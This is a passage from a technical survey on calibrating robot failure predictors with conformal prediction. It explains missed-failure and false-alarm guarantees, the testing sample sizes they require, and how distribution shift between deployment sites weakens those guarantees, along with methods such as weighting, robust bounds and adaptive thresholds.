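An engineer with 30 failures also has to decide how many to use for training the predictor and how many to keep for calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses every failure for both. A person watches the policy and stops any run that looks unsafe. The system stores the robot's state at that moment, and in later runs it warns whenever the robot's state is too close to a stored one.

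To decide what "too close" means, the system measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour among the others. Suppose five runs failed at 0, 1, 3, 10 and 11 metres along a corridor. The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 metres. If the system warns within the largest of these, 2 metres, it will miss at most one future failure in six on average. It stays silent between 5 and 8 metres, where no run has failed. Normally this kind of calibration requires a new calculation for every new state, which is swapped in for each old one in turn. Feldman and colleagues prove that for nearest-neighbour distances, a single threshold computed in advance gives the same protection.

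The guarantee also holds for whole runs. The theorem limits how often a run that the person would have stopped has no alarm at its last state, and this includes every such run with no alarms. An alarm at the moment when the person would have intervened therefore counts as a success, even though it may leave a fallback no time to act. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping runs early or storing the state from several steps before the failure.

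Their improved score subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, so the system is less likely to warn where the robot has often flown safely. They calibrated the system on 25 crashes from a simulation in which a drone's planner didn't know about some obstacles and crashed in 52% of runs. Over 20 repetitions with 500 test runs each, the rate of crashes without warning stayed within the average limit. The improved score raised fewer false alarms than most standard classifiers and about as many as the best of them, a random forest, which had to set aside 10 of the 25 crashes for calibration.

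Another test of the method used a neural network that flies a drone through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. The system compressed each image to 400 numbers and compared images by distance, so it needed no access to the policy's weights. With 30 of the stopped flights used for calibration, the average miss rate was below the target for every type of compression. Simple statistical compression gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large general-purpose image model.

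The guarantee covers what this particular person would have stopped, which may differ from what would have crashed. It also holds only on average over possible data sets. Feldman and colleagues note that the beta formula doesn't directly apply when the same failures are used for both training and calibration, so an engineer who wants high confidence still needs to keep some failures out of training and use them only for calibration.

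### Thresholds set from successful runs

Many robot detectors apply Luo and colleagues' ranking argument to successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) records the highest danger score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these scores. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it triggers a false alarm with probability 1/20, or 5%. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that sounded its alarm at random in 5% of runs would satisfy it while missing 95% of failures.

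Agia explains that he limits false alarms because nobody would use a system that raises them constantly. Operators need that protection, but a buyer could misread "5% error, guaranteed" as a statement about crashes rather than false alarms.

Some of these guarantees are weaker than they appear. The threshold in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits a small correction for the size of the calibration set, so the paper calls its error level approximate. With 20 calibration runs, for example, omitting the correction can raise the average false-alarm rate from 4.8% to about 9.5%. Ward and colleagues average the thresholds from 32 random halves of their successful runs to reduce the influence of any one half, but the ranking argument does not cover an average of several thresholds.

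A threshold can also vary during the run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses 30% of its calibration runs to find the typical score at each moment and the other 70% to measure how far successful runs stray from it. This allows for tasks where a normal stage, such as grasping, looks risky, but it assumes that new runs keep the same pace. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps its threshold constant because a robot may move more slowly in unfamiliar conditions. Its guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions.

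An engineer who has both failed and successful runs can calibrate on each group separately, as Vovk describes for classifiers in general. She uses the failures to find how cautious the threshold must be to catch enough of them, and the successes to find how cautious it can be without raising too many false alarms. If no threshold meets both requirements, the score doesn't separate failures from successes well enough, and she needs a better predictor or a looser limit.

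### What an alarm means when failures are rare

Neither error rate is the chance that the policy is about to fail when the alarm sounds. Bayes' rule gives that chance. For a policy with failure rate p and a predictor with missed-failure rate m and false-alarm rate f,

chance of failure after an alarm = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

In Luo and colleagues' test, the grasping system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms in 11% of successes. If the gripper fails in 20% of attempts, then in 1,000 attempts the system catches 190 of 200 failures and interrupts 88 of 800 successes, so about 68% of its alarms are correct. If the gripper fails in 1% of attempts, only 8% of the alarms are correct, and at a failure rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% are.

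The alarm is still informative in the last case, since a run that triggers it is more than eight times as likely to fail as an average run. But a worker who checks a hundred alarms and finds one real problem will probably stop checking carefully. For about half of the alarms to be correct at a failure rate of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate must also be about 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 successful runs without a false alarm, which is feasible because a policy this reliable produces successes quickly. Building a score that meets the limit without missing most failures is much harder.

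### Proving that failures are very rare

Collecting 59 failures takes about 59,000 runs at a failure rate of 0.1%. Testing in difficult places would be quicker, and the higher failure rate there wouldn't affect the guarantee, because conformal calibration on failures ignores the successes. But difficult places can also change the mix of failures, which the guarantee depends on.

A failure predictor can make a robot much safer, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to prove a given level of safety. Suppose an operator will accept one failure without warning in 10,000 runs. As Feldman and colleagues point out, the rate of such failures is at most the policy's failure rate times the limit on the share of failures the predictor misses. If the policy fails in 10% of runs, the predictor can miss at most 0.1% of failures. Guaranteeing that on average takes 999 failures, or about 10,000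 runs. If the policy fails in 1% of runs, the predictor can miss at most 1% of failures, which takes 99 failures to guarantee on average, again about 10,000 runs. For 95% confidence, the number of runs rises to about 30,000 in both cases.

The amount of testing required becomes impractical at the failure rates that aviation demands. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems as they certify aircraft. For an automatic braking system, it adopts the aviation limit of one critical failure in a billion operating hours, at 99% confidence, and it suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. Even with no failures, that formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ independent one-hour trials. The exact calculation requires 4.6 billion, which would take one system about 525,000 years of continuous operation, or a fleet of 10,000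 more than 50 years. The software would have to stay unchanged throughout, and one failure would raise the exact requirement to about 6.6 billion hours.

Levy and Perl use a tool called RoMA, which needs far fewer trials because it assumes the data follow a bell curve. It makes many small random changes to an input, records how close the network comes to a wrong answer each time, and fits the curve to the results. The estimated chance of an actual error is the area under the far end of the curve. For a chance of one in a billion, that end lies six standard deviations from the centre, but a few thousand samples rarely reach beyond four. A statistical test can therefore confirm that the middle of the data looks bell-shaped, but it can't check the part of the curve that the claim depends on. In one comparison that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA's estimate differed from the exact answer by 0.17 percentage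 points, which is accurate enough for many purposes but more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

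## What a change of conditions does to the guarantee

All the bounds and sample sizes so far assume deployment runs come from the same distribution as the predictor's data. If the runs come from a different distribution, collecting more of the original data only measures the wrong distribution more precisely. How much the guarantee weakens depends on what has changed. A small change usually worsens the missed-failure rate more than the false-alarm rate.

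### Four kinds of change

Suppose a robot arm moves parcels from a conveyor belt into a cart and sometimes drops one. Its owners calibrated a failure predictor in one depot and now want to use it in another, where four things could differ.

| What changes | Example | Missed-failure rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of known situations | More plastic bags, fewer boxes | Changes if the predictor misses more drops of one kind | Changes if one kind causes more false alarms |
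| New situations | A wrapping that the data don't include | Can rise sharply | Can rise, usually less |
| Failure rate alone | Twice as many overfilled parcels, which the arm drops in the familiar way | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Link between what the predictor sees and what happens | Gripper pads harden, so parcels slip | Rises | Rises if the pads become stickier instead |

A new mix of known situations can raise the false-alarm rate, just as it raised the missed-failure rate in the glass-door example. Suppose the arm drops boxes and bags at the same rate, and the predictor raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs with boxes and 20% with bags. If bags go from 10% of the parcels to 50%, the false-alarm rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%.

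A higher failure rate doesn't change a predictor's miss rate or false-alarm rate, as long as failures and successful runs each still look like those in the data. But it can invalidate a bound on total error, such as the main one in Farid and colleagues' paper. A predictor that misses 20% of failures and raises false alarms in 2% of successful runs is wrong in 5.6% of runs when a fifth of them fail, but in 11% when half of them fail. Separate bounds on the two error rates would still hold.

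Hardened gripper pads are difficult to notice because the camera images look the same as before. The predictor raises no alarm because similar images preceded successful runs in its data. With stickier pads, the arm would hold parcels that it used to drop, so alarms that used to be correct would become false.

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardise statisticians' names for these changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. In prior probability shift, outcomes become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Researchers had used these terms so loosely that some published definitions of covariate shift contradicted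 others.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues apply the term covariate shift only where the inputs cause the outcome, and prior probability shift only where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Robot failures don't fit neatly into either group. A badly placed parcel causes a drop, but overfilling causes both the drop and the bulge in the camera image. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also consider cases where the inputs and their link to the outcome change together, which they call rare and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Such cases may be less rare in robotics, since a new depot can easily have different parcels, different lighting and an older gripper.

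The data can also differ from deployment even when nothing in the depot has changed. If robots upload their logs only where the wireless signal is good, the data will contain too few runs from the far corners of the building.

### Why a few new runs can undo the guarantee

Suppose the arm drops 2% of parcels in the first depot and the predictor misses 5% of those drops. In the second depot, 1% of parcels have a new wrapping. The arm always drops these, and the predictor never raises an alarm. Everything else is the same. Out of 10,000 runs:

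- 9,900 involve familiar parcels. The arm drops 198 of them, and the predictor misses about 10 of those drops.
- 100 involve the new wrapping. The arm drops all 100, and the predictor misses every one.

The predictor therefore misses about 110 of 298 drops, so the missed-failure rate has risen from 5% to about 37%.

Only one run in a hundred is new, but these runs account for a third of all drops. In general, if a share s of runs is new, familiar runs fail at rate p and new ones at rate r, then the new runs' share of all failures is

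w = s × r / [s × r + (1 − s) × p].

The missed-failure rate becomes (1 − w) × m + w × n, where w is the share of failures that come from new runs, m is the missed-failure rate for familiar runs, and n is the rate for new ones. When the policy rarely fails on familiar runs, even a few new runs can account for a large share of all failures, so a guarantee is easier to invalidate for a good policy than for a poor one. If 1% of runs were new, the missed-failure rate would be about 10% if the arm dropped a fifth of familiar parcels, but 91% if it dropped only one in a thousand.

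If a policy fails in 2% of runs and 5% of those failures go undetected, one additional undetected failure in about every 900 runs doubles the missed-failure rate to 10%. An operator would need about 2,700 runs for a 95% chance of encountering at least one of these additional failures.

New runs raise the missed-failure rate only slightly if they seldom fail. If the arm dropped only 2% of the newly wrapped parcels, the rate would rise to just under 6%, even if every drop went undetected. The false-alarm rate is also fairly stable, because successful runs are common. A rate of 8% would rise only to 8.9% if the new wrapping were harmless but always triggered an alarm. A guarantee that limits false alarms but not missed failures can therefore still roughly hold when a small share of runs are new.

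A general bound shows the same contrast. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) reports that Barber and colleagues proved in 2023 that conformal prediction loses at most as much coverage as the total variation distance between calibration and deployment scores. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. If 1% of runs are new, the distance over all runs is at most 1 percentage point. But a guarantee on missed failures depends only on the failing runs, where the distance can be as large as 34 points.

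### Two depots that look the same

Suppose the engineer studies the new depot before using the predictor there. She takes thousands of pictures of the newly wrapped parcels but has no labelled runs with them. The wrapping might be ordinary paper, in which case the arm never drops a parcel, or it might have a slippery coating that makes the arm drop every one. The coating doesn't show in the pictures, and the predictor's other inputs are the same in both cases until it's too late for a fallback.

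The predictor gets the same inputs in both cases, so it raises alarms equally often. Let a be the share of newly wrapped parcels that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate for these parcels is a if the wrapping is paper, and the missed-failure rate is 1 − a if it is slippery, so the two rates add up to 100% for any predictor. To keep missed failures at or below 5% in both cases, the predictor has to raise an alarm for at least 95% of these parcels, and to rule out missed failures it has to do so for all of them. If the wrapping turns out to be paper, all of those alarms are false.

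The same argument applies to familiar parcels if the outcome of handling them may have changed too. If ordinary brown boxes could also have the slippery coating, only an alarm that always sounds would be safe, and the arm would do no useful work.

Labels would help, unlike more pictures or a larger network. In this extreme example, the engineer could settle the question by letting the arm lift one parcel, at the risk of dropping it. A sensor that measures friction would also help, because the inputs would then differ between the two cases.

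She can't even work out from the pictures alone how often the policy will fail, since here it will either never fail or always fail. More generally, estimating the share of each outcome from unlabelled inputs is an ill-posed problem unless one limits how the conditions may have changed (Tasche, 2023).

### Impossibility theorems

Domain adaptation is the study of how to use labelled data from one distribution to make predictions in another. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved two theorems with arguments like the one about the wrapping. Their learner has labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled examples from the new ones. They consider three assumptions:

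- **Covariate shift:** any given input has the same chance of each outcome in the old and new conditions.
- **Similar inputs:** simple rules can hardly distinguish the old inputs from the new ones.
- **A shared predictor:** at least one predictor in the class that the learner considers makes few errors in both conditions.

Covariate shift combined with only one of the other assumptions is not enough for a guarantee. For any learning method and any amount of data, there is a case where the method has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the new inputs wrong.

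The parcel example satisfies covariate shift because no old picture shows the new wrapping, so no input has changed its outcome. It also has a shared predictor, because one of two simple rules, to always or never raise an alarm for the new wrapping, is right in the new depot and causes no errors in the old one. The engineer can't tell which rule that is. The theorem requires a class of predictors whose alarm regions are nested on some set of inputs, as they are for an adjustable threshold.

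Their construction for covariate shift with similar inputs can be illustrated with two depots. Parcels in the old depot are all an odd number of millimetres wide, those in the new depot are all an even number, and the arm lifts every parcel in the old depot. A rule such as "between 200 and 300 millimetres" can't distinguish the depots. Covariate shift holds because no width occurs in both, but for the same reason the assumption gives no information about the even widths, so the arm might lift all of the new parcels or drop them all. This theorem applies when the predictors' VC dimension (the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way) is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

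Nobody expects odd and even widths to behave differently, but camera images raise a similar problem. Two images are almost never identical, so an engineer who assumes only that identical images have the same outcome can predict very little about new ones. The engineer also has to assume that similar images usually have similar outcomes.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared predictor are enough together, so assuming covariate shift as well is redundant. The engineer can use unlabelled pictures to check whether the inputs are similar, but to check for a shared predictor she needs outcomes from the new depot.

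Ben-David and colleagues also show that re-weighting, which gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs, can help or hurt. They describe two tasks with the same labelled examples. In one, re-weighting cuts the error from 100% to nearly zero, and in the other it raises the error from zero to nearly 100%.

Even under stronger assumptions, learning can require too much data, as Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. A formula in Ben-David's 2012 talk, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, assumes that the change is a covariate shift, that no input becomes more than twice as common, and that the learner knows a very simple class containing a perfect predictor for the new conditions. The number of examples needed in the worst case still grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. A depth image of only four pixels, with 1,000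 possible distances each, has a trillion possible values. Reaching 5% error with 95% confidence could then take almost 900,000 examples, although most of them could be unlabelled.

These theorems concern total error, so a constant alarm can still satisfy a bound on missed failures alone.

#### Recognising what is new

Raising an alarm for everything unfamiliar would catch the slippery wrapping only if the system recognised it as unfamiliar. Recognising such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a program can learn to do this from familiar data alone. They model deployment as a mixture of familiar and new inputs in unknown proportions, as in the parcel example. They call detection learnable if one method approaches the performance of the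 best detector in its class as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every mixture they allow.

If the inputs can be any mixture of familiar and new ones, detection is not learnable for any class that offers a real choice of detectors. One reason is that new inputs may look exactly like familiar ones. Even if the two never overlap, detection is not learnable when three conditions hold: for every input, at least one detector in the class would flag it as new; the class has a finite VC dimension; and there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar. The first two conditions are normal for neural networks.

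Digital cameras can produce only a finite number of images, so the third condition doesn't strictly hold for them. But Fang and colleagues show that when the set of inputs is finite, with one familiar class and no overlap between familiar and new data, detection is learnable only if the set of candidate detectors contains nearly every possible detector. Learning is easier when there are only finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can come close to the best performance on both the familiar data and every kind of new data that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere.

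Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, object that detectors do much better in practice than such results suggest. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. This helps explain why detectors often work, but it is less useful for certification, because an engineer must know how many runs are enough for her own depot.

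### What structure has to provide

Real depots don't change in such contrived ways. A new wrapping usually behaves like similar wrappings, and a new building has the same physics as the old one. Ben-David and colleagues accept this and point out that animals, people and learning programs all adapt successfully to new conditions. The theorems show only that a guarantee requires an assumption about the change, so an engineer who relies on similarities between the old and new conditions has to state what they are.

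They suggest three tests for such an assumption. An expert in the field should be able to judge whether it holds, it should be mathematically precise, and a guarantee should follow from it. In 2010 they had the impression that very few assumptions then in use passed all three. A depot manager can judge whether "the new depot is much like the old one", but no guarantee follows from that. Covariate shift is precise, but it isn't enough for a guarantee on its own. Another possible assumption is that no kind of failing run will more than double its share of all failures. The missed-failure rate can then at most double, but this assumption excludes new kinds of failure, and few managers could vouch for the factor of two.

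For a failure predictor, the assumption must also hold for the failing runs specifically. Even if an engineer shows that 99% of runs in the new depot are just like the old ones, the missed-failure rate could still be 37%. She also needs evidence from outside the calibration data, such as a list of the wrappings the depot's customers use and a few test lifts with each.

### When the average hides the failures

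Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested a less contrived change on three classifiers that match images with text descriptions. For each image, conformal prediction produced a set of possible labels, with a threshold chosen so that the set would contain the correct label 90% of the time. The percentage of sets that contain the correct label is called coverage. Sharma and Dutta calibrated the threshold on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and then tested it on drawings of the same kinds of object.

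Average coverage on the drawings fell only to about 86%, but it was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the classes and zero for the worst class. Chance doesn't explain this, because with 50 drawings per class and a true coverage of 90%, almost no class would fall below 70%. For a failure predictor, the classes could be kinds of failure. If ten kinds are equally common, a predictor that detects nine of them 95.5% of the time and never detects the tenth also has an average detection rate of 86%.

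Sharma and Dutta tried several repairs. Using the photographs to set a separate threshold for each class helped on other photographs but not on drawings. A method that used unlabelled drawings brought average coverage back to 89–90%, but coverage for the worst class stayed at zero. Raising the target from 90% to 99.9% increased the worst class's coverage to only 31% for one model, and the average set then contained 453 of the 1,000 labels, too many to be of much use. Only labelled drawings of every class helped much, raising the worst class's coverage to about 75%.

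A class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs were poor predictors of its coverage on drawings, with correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19. The classes that lost coverage were mostly those whose drawings the models failed to recognise, and Sharma and Dutta can't fully separate this failure from the effect of the calibration. They measured coverage, not actual harm. They cite another study that found the same pattern in standard image classifiers, so it isn't specific to models that use text.

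Average coverage can also fall below the guaranteed level. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, it fell to between 65% and 82%, depending on the model. Lee trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and tested them on later ones. Although all eight tasks covered the same period, the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Coverage fell most in tasks that relied on details such as transaction numbers, which rarely reappear.

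Lee also ran standard statistical tests for a change in the data. They detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results barely correlated with how much coverage was lost. He proposes checking instead how heavily a classifier relies on its most important input. That reliance predicted the loss of coverage fairly well for the type of decision-tree model he used, but much less well for neural networks, and most failure predictors are neural networks.

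## Assumptions about the change that allow a new guarantee

An engineer who knows something about how the second parcel depot differs from the first can prove a new limit on missed failures there. The less she knows, the more recorded failures she needs, or the more often the robot has to stop. If she can collect a few dozen failures in the second depot, ordinary conformal calibration on those failures is enough. The methods below are for when she can't, usually because failures there are too rare or too dangerous to collect.

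### When the mix of situations changes in a known way

Suppose the arm dropped 90 boxes and 10 bags in the first depot, and that it drops the same fraction of each. In the second depot, bags make up 55% of parcels instead of 10%. Each recorded bag failure should then count 5.5 times (55/10), and each box failure 0.5 times (45/90).

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proved that such weights restore the average guarantee of conformal prediction. The weight of a situation is its frequency in the new conditions divided by its frequency in the old ones. The proof assumes covariate shift, meaning that a given situation leads to failure as often as before. Only the ratios between weights matter, because a common factor cancels out. The engineer can therefore calculate the weights from all parcels and apply them to the failures alone, without knowing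 how often the policy will fail in the new depot.

To decide whether to warn about a new parcel, the system adds the parcel's weight to the weights of all recorded failures that looked at least as safe. For a 5% target, it stays silent only if this sum is at most 5% of the total weight of the new parcel and all recorded failures. A new box has a weight of 0.5 out of 100.5, so the system can stay silent if at most nine recorded box failures and no recorded bag failures looked at least as safe. A new bag has a weight of 5.5 out of 105.5, or 5.2%, which is already over the limit, so the system has to warn about every bag, however safe it looks. Ten more recorded box failures would lower a bag's share to just under 5%, and the system could then stay silent about a bag that looked safer than every recorded failure.

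Weights also make the threshold less reliable, because it depends heavily on a few cases. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 325, so the 100 failures count as about 31.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They changed the mix of test conditions and built intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits, the intervals contained it 82.2% of the time without weights and 90.8% with them. The weighted results varied more from split to split, by about as much as the rule of thumb predicts.

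They also estimated the weights from unlabelled data. A classifier learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and if it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). This worked well, with 91.0% coverage, but each measurement had only five inputs. One type of classifier sometimes gave an input p = 1, which made the weight infinite, so they limited p to between 1% and 99%. For a parcel with a new wrapping, an infinite weight would be correct, and capping it would hide the fact that no old failure can represent that parcel.

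Camera images make this difficulty worse, because a classifier might distinguish two depots perfectly by the colour of the floor, and the weights would then be useless. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest weighting by a simpler cause of the change if there is one. This could be the type of parcel, provided that each type, such as bags, looks and behaves the same in both depots. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* derives weights in the same way for label shift, where the frequency of outcomes changes. An engineer could treat kinds of failure as outcomes, but she would have to know how common each kind will be.

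#### High confidence with weights

These weights give only an average guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes an earlier method by Park and colleagues that gives a high-confidence guarantee. It keeps each recorded case with a probability proportional to its weight, so the remaining cases are a fair sample of the new conditions. In the example, the method keeps all ten bag failures and one in eleven box failures, about 18 in total. The engineer would have to start with about 325 failures to end up with the 59 needed for 95% confidence in a 5% limit.

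This method wastes data when a very rare situation becomes somewhat less rare. Pournaderi considers a group that grows from 0.05% to 1% of cases. Its weight is about 21, so Park and colleagues' method keeps only about 5% of the data, even though the group's share of new cases is still below the 5% error rate that the target allows. Pournaderi proves that with the ordinary weighted threshold, the loss depends mainly on the average weight of the most heavily weighted 5% of new cases, which is 5.2 in this example. Some loss is unavoidable, because for any threshold rule there are scores for which the error varies at least as much as the rule of thumb suggests, up to a constant.

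Weights give no protection if the gripper pads harden, because every weight is then 1 and the threshold doesn't change.

### When only the size of the change is known

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue that a change in only the mix of situations is no more plausible than other changes, especially when an unrecorded factor affects the outcome. They assume only that the new distribution is within a stated distance of the old one, and set the threshold for the worst distribution within that distance.

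The calculation is simplest for total variation distance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses this distance in predicting whether a robot will meet a formal specification. If the distributions of failing runs in the two depots differ by at most 2% in total variation, the missed-failure rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. To guarantee a missed-failure rate of at most 5% in the new depot, the engineer therefore calibrates at 3% in the old one. This takes at least 33 failures, because 1/34 is just under 3%.

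The number of failures needed for calibration rises steeply as the permitted change approaches the 5% target. A limit of 4% leaves a calibration target of 1%, which requires 99 failures, and a limit of 4.9% requires 999. At 5%, only a constant alarm satisfies the guarantee. Underestimating the change weakens the guarantee gradually. If the engineer assumes a change of 2% and the true change is 3%, the average missed-failure rate could rise to 6%.

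#### The value of knowing what changed

The total variation distance between the box and bag failures in the two depots is 45%, far too large for a 5% target. Cauchois and colleagues use other measures of distance, including the chi-squared divergence, which here is the average squared difference between the weights and 1. It equals 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 4.5², or 2.25. If the missed-failure rate is m in the old depot, it is at most

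m + √[2.25 × m × (1 − m)]

in any new depot within that divergence. To keep this below 5%, the engineer has to calibrate at about 0.11%, which takes about 940 failures. If she knows that the change consists of more bags, she can use the weights and needs only slightly more than 100. The extra failures protect her against every other change of the same size.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats a change in which situations occur separately from a change in what happens in a given situation. This makes the result less conservative than it would be with a single limit on both changes together. In the depot, the engineer could reweight the data to account for the extra bags and keep a safety margin for harder gripper pads.

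#### Where a limit of 2% could come from

Measuring the change directly requires failures from the new depot. Suppose the predictor misses exactly 5% of failures in both depots, and the engineer compares 100 failures from each. The two measured rates will typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance, so she can't confirm a limit of 2%. She would need thousands of failures to do that, but only 19 from the new depot to calibrate there directly.

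Runs without known outcomes are easier to collect, but using them requires ruling out a much smaller change. If the policy fails in 2% of runs, a total variation distance of 0.04% over all runs (4 runs in 10,000) allows a distance of 2% among the failures.

A limit on the distribution shift can sometimes be calculated from a known physical change. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, a robot arm picks up a box placed at random in a square 20 centimetres wide. For the test, they moved the square by 1 centimetre in both directions. The old and new squares overlap by 90.25%, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is 9.75%. Processing data can't increase this distance, so if nothing else changes, the same limit applies to any score computed from a run. Zhao and colleagues estimated distances of 5.1% and 7.6% for the scores they used.

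Moving the square by 1 centimetre is therefore too much for a 5% target. The simulation used a target of 20%, and its guarantee covered all runs, not just failures. To get a limit of 2% from the geometry, the engineer would need to know that the square had moved by no more than about 2 millimetres in each direction, and even that limit would apply to all runs.

A follow-up by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested simulated drones. They lowered the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9 and, for a single drone, estimated a distance of 17.2% between the old and new conditions. In a test with five drones, the corrected method met its 80% target and the uncorrected one fell short. But they estimated the change from 500 runs at the new speed, and anyone with that many runs could calibrate on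 them directly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on the change is often not known in advance, and suggest treating it as an adjustable safety margin, as engineers do in robust control.

Differences among past conditions give some guidance on the size of the margin. Cauchois and colleagues look for parts of the calibration data where the predictor does unusually badly and set the threshold so that it works there too. They argue that future data could differ from the average at least as much as these parts do, but they call this way of choosing the limit a heuristic.

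A company with six depots can apply the idea without estimating a distance. It calibrates separately on the failures from each depot and uses the most cautious of the six thresholds. With a 5% target, this takes at least 19 failures from each depot, or 114 in total. The average guarantee then holds in a seventh depot if its failures resemble a mixture, in any proportions, of those from the other six. It may not hold if the seventh depot handles a wrapping that none of the others do.

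Using the same procedures in the new depot does not prove that the change is small. Cauchois and colleagues cite a study in which researchers built new test sets for two well-known image collections by closely following the original procedures. The accuracy of existing classifiers still fell by 3% to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other.

### When outcomes arrive later

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how conditions change. They assume that the system learns the outcome of each case afterwards and can adjust its threshold before later ones. Applied to missed failures, their update rule is

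α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

Here α is the missed-failure rate the engineer wants, and α_t is the rate the system is currently calibrated to. The error err_t is 1 if the system missed the latest failure and 0 if it warned in time. The step size γ sets how much each result changes α_t. With α at 5% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.475 percentage points and a correct warning raises it by 0.025, so 19 correct warnings cancel out one miss.

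If α_t falls below zero, the system warns constantly and can't miss another failure until α_t has risen again. It therefore never falls below −γ, and for a similar reason it never rises above 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives a limit on the average error after T failures:

|average error − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT).

This holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. The same argument gives a tighter limit on excess misses. After T failures, the system has missed at most α₁/γ + 1 more than the αT the target allows. With a target and starting value of 5% and a step size of 0.005, the excess is at most 11, so after 1,000 failures the system has missed at most 61, or 6.1%.

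All 11 of those excess misses can come at the very start. Gibbs and Candès applied their method to stock-market volatility and election forecasts, where many good intervals can make up for one bad one. A hundred correct landings can't make up for a drone hitting a person. A larger step size makes the system react more strongly after the first miss, but it can't prevent that miss. The long-run average also allows a useless system that alarms constantly through 19 failures and stays silent for the 20th.

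When an alarm stops a run, the operator also doesn't learn how the run would have ended. If the operator records only the misses, α_t can only fall, and the system will eventually warn all the time. To avoid this, the operator has to let some runs continue under close supervision after an alarm, or repeat them somewhere safe.

The method is better suited to limiting false alarms, because an unnecessary stop is usually harmless. But if the system relaxes its threshold to reduce false alarms, it will also miss more failures, so the engineer should set a limit in advance on how far the threshold can move.

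### When the system may decline cases

A system that doesn't have to decide every case can avoid some of the impossibility results. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the learner labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, and let it decline to predict some of the new ones. A failure predictor would decline by starting the fallback or calling a person.

Their algorithm has three steps:

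1. It trains a predictor on the labelled old cases.
2. It searches the same class of predictors for one that agrees with the first on nearly all the old cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. It declines the new cases on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no predictor in the class disagrees on more than a small share of the remaining cases.

One predictor might treat the unfamiliar wrapping as paper and another as slippery. Both fit every old parcel, so the algorithm declines parcels with that wrapping.

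The proof assumes that one predictor in the class is correct in both the old and new conditions. This predictor agrees with the trained one on nearly all old cases, so the search will find it if the two still disagree on many new ones. When the search ends, the trained predictor can therefore be wrong on only a few of the cases it hasn't declined. It also declines few cases like the old ones, because the predictors agree on those.

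The share of errors on new cases and the share of unnecessary refusals on old ones both shrink roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of cases and d is the VC dimension of the class. The error limit holds even if an adversary chooses the new cases. The share of new cases that the system declines can be as high as the share of old cases it declines plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If every parcel in the new depot has a new wrapping, the robot might decline them all.

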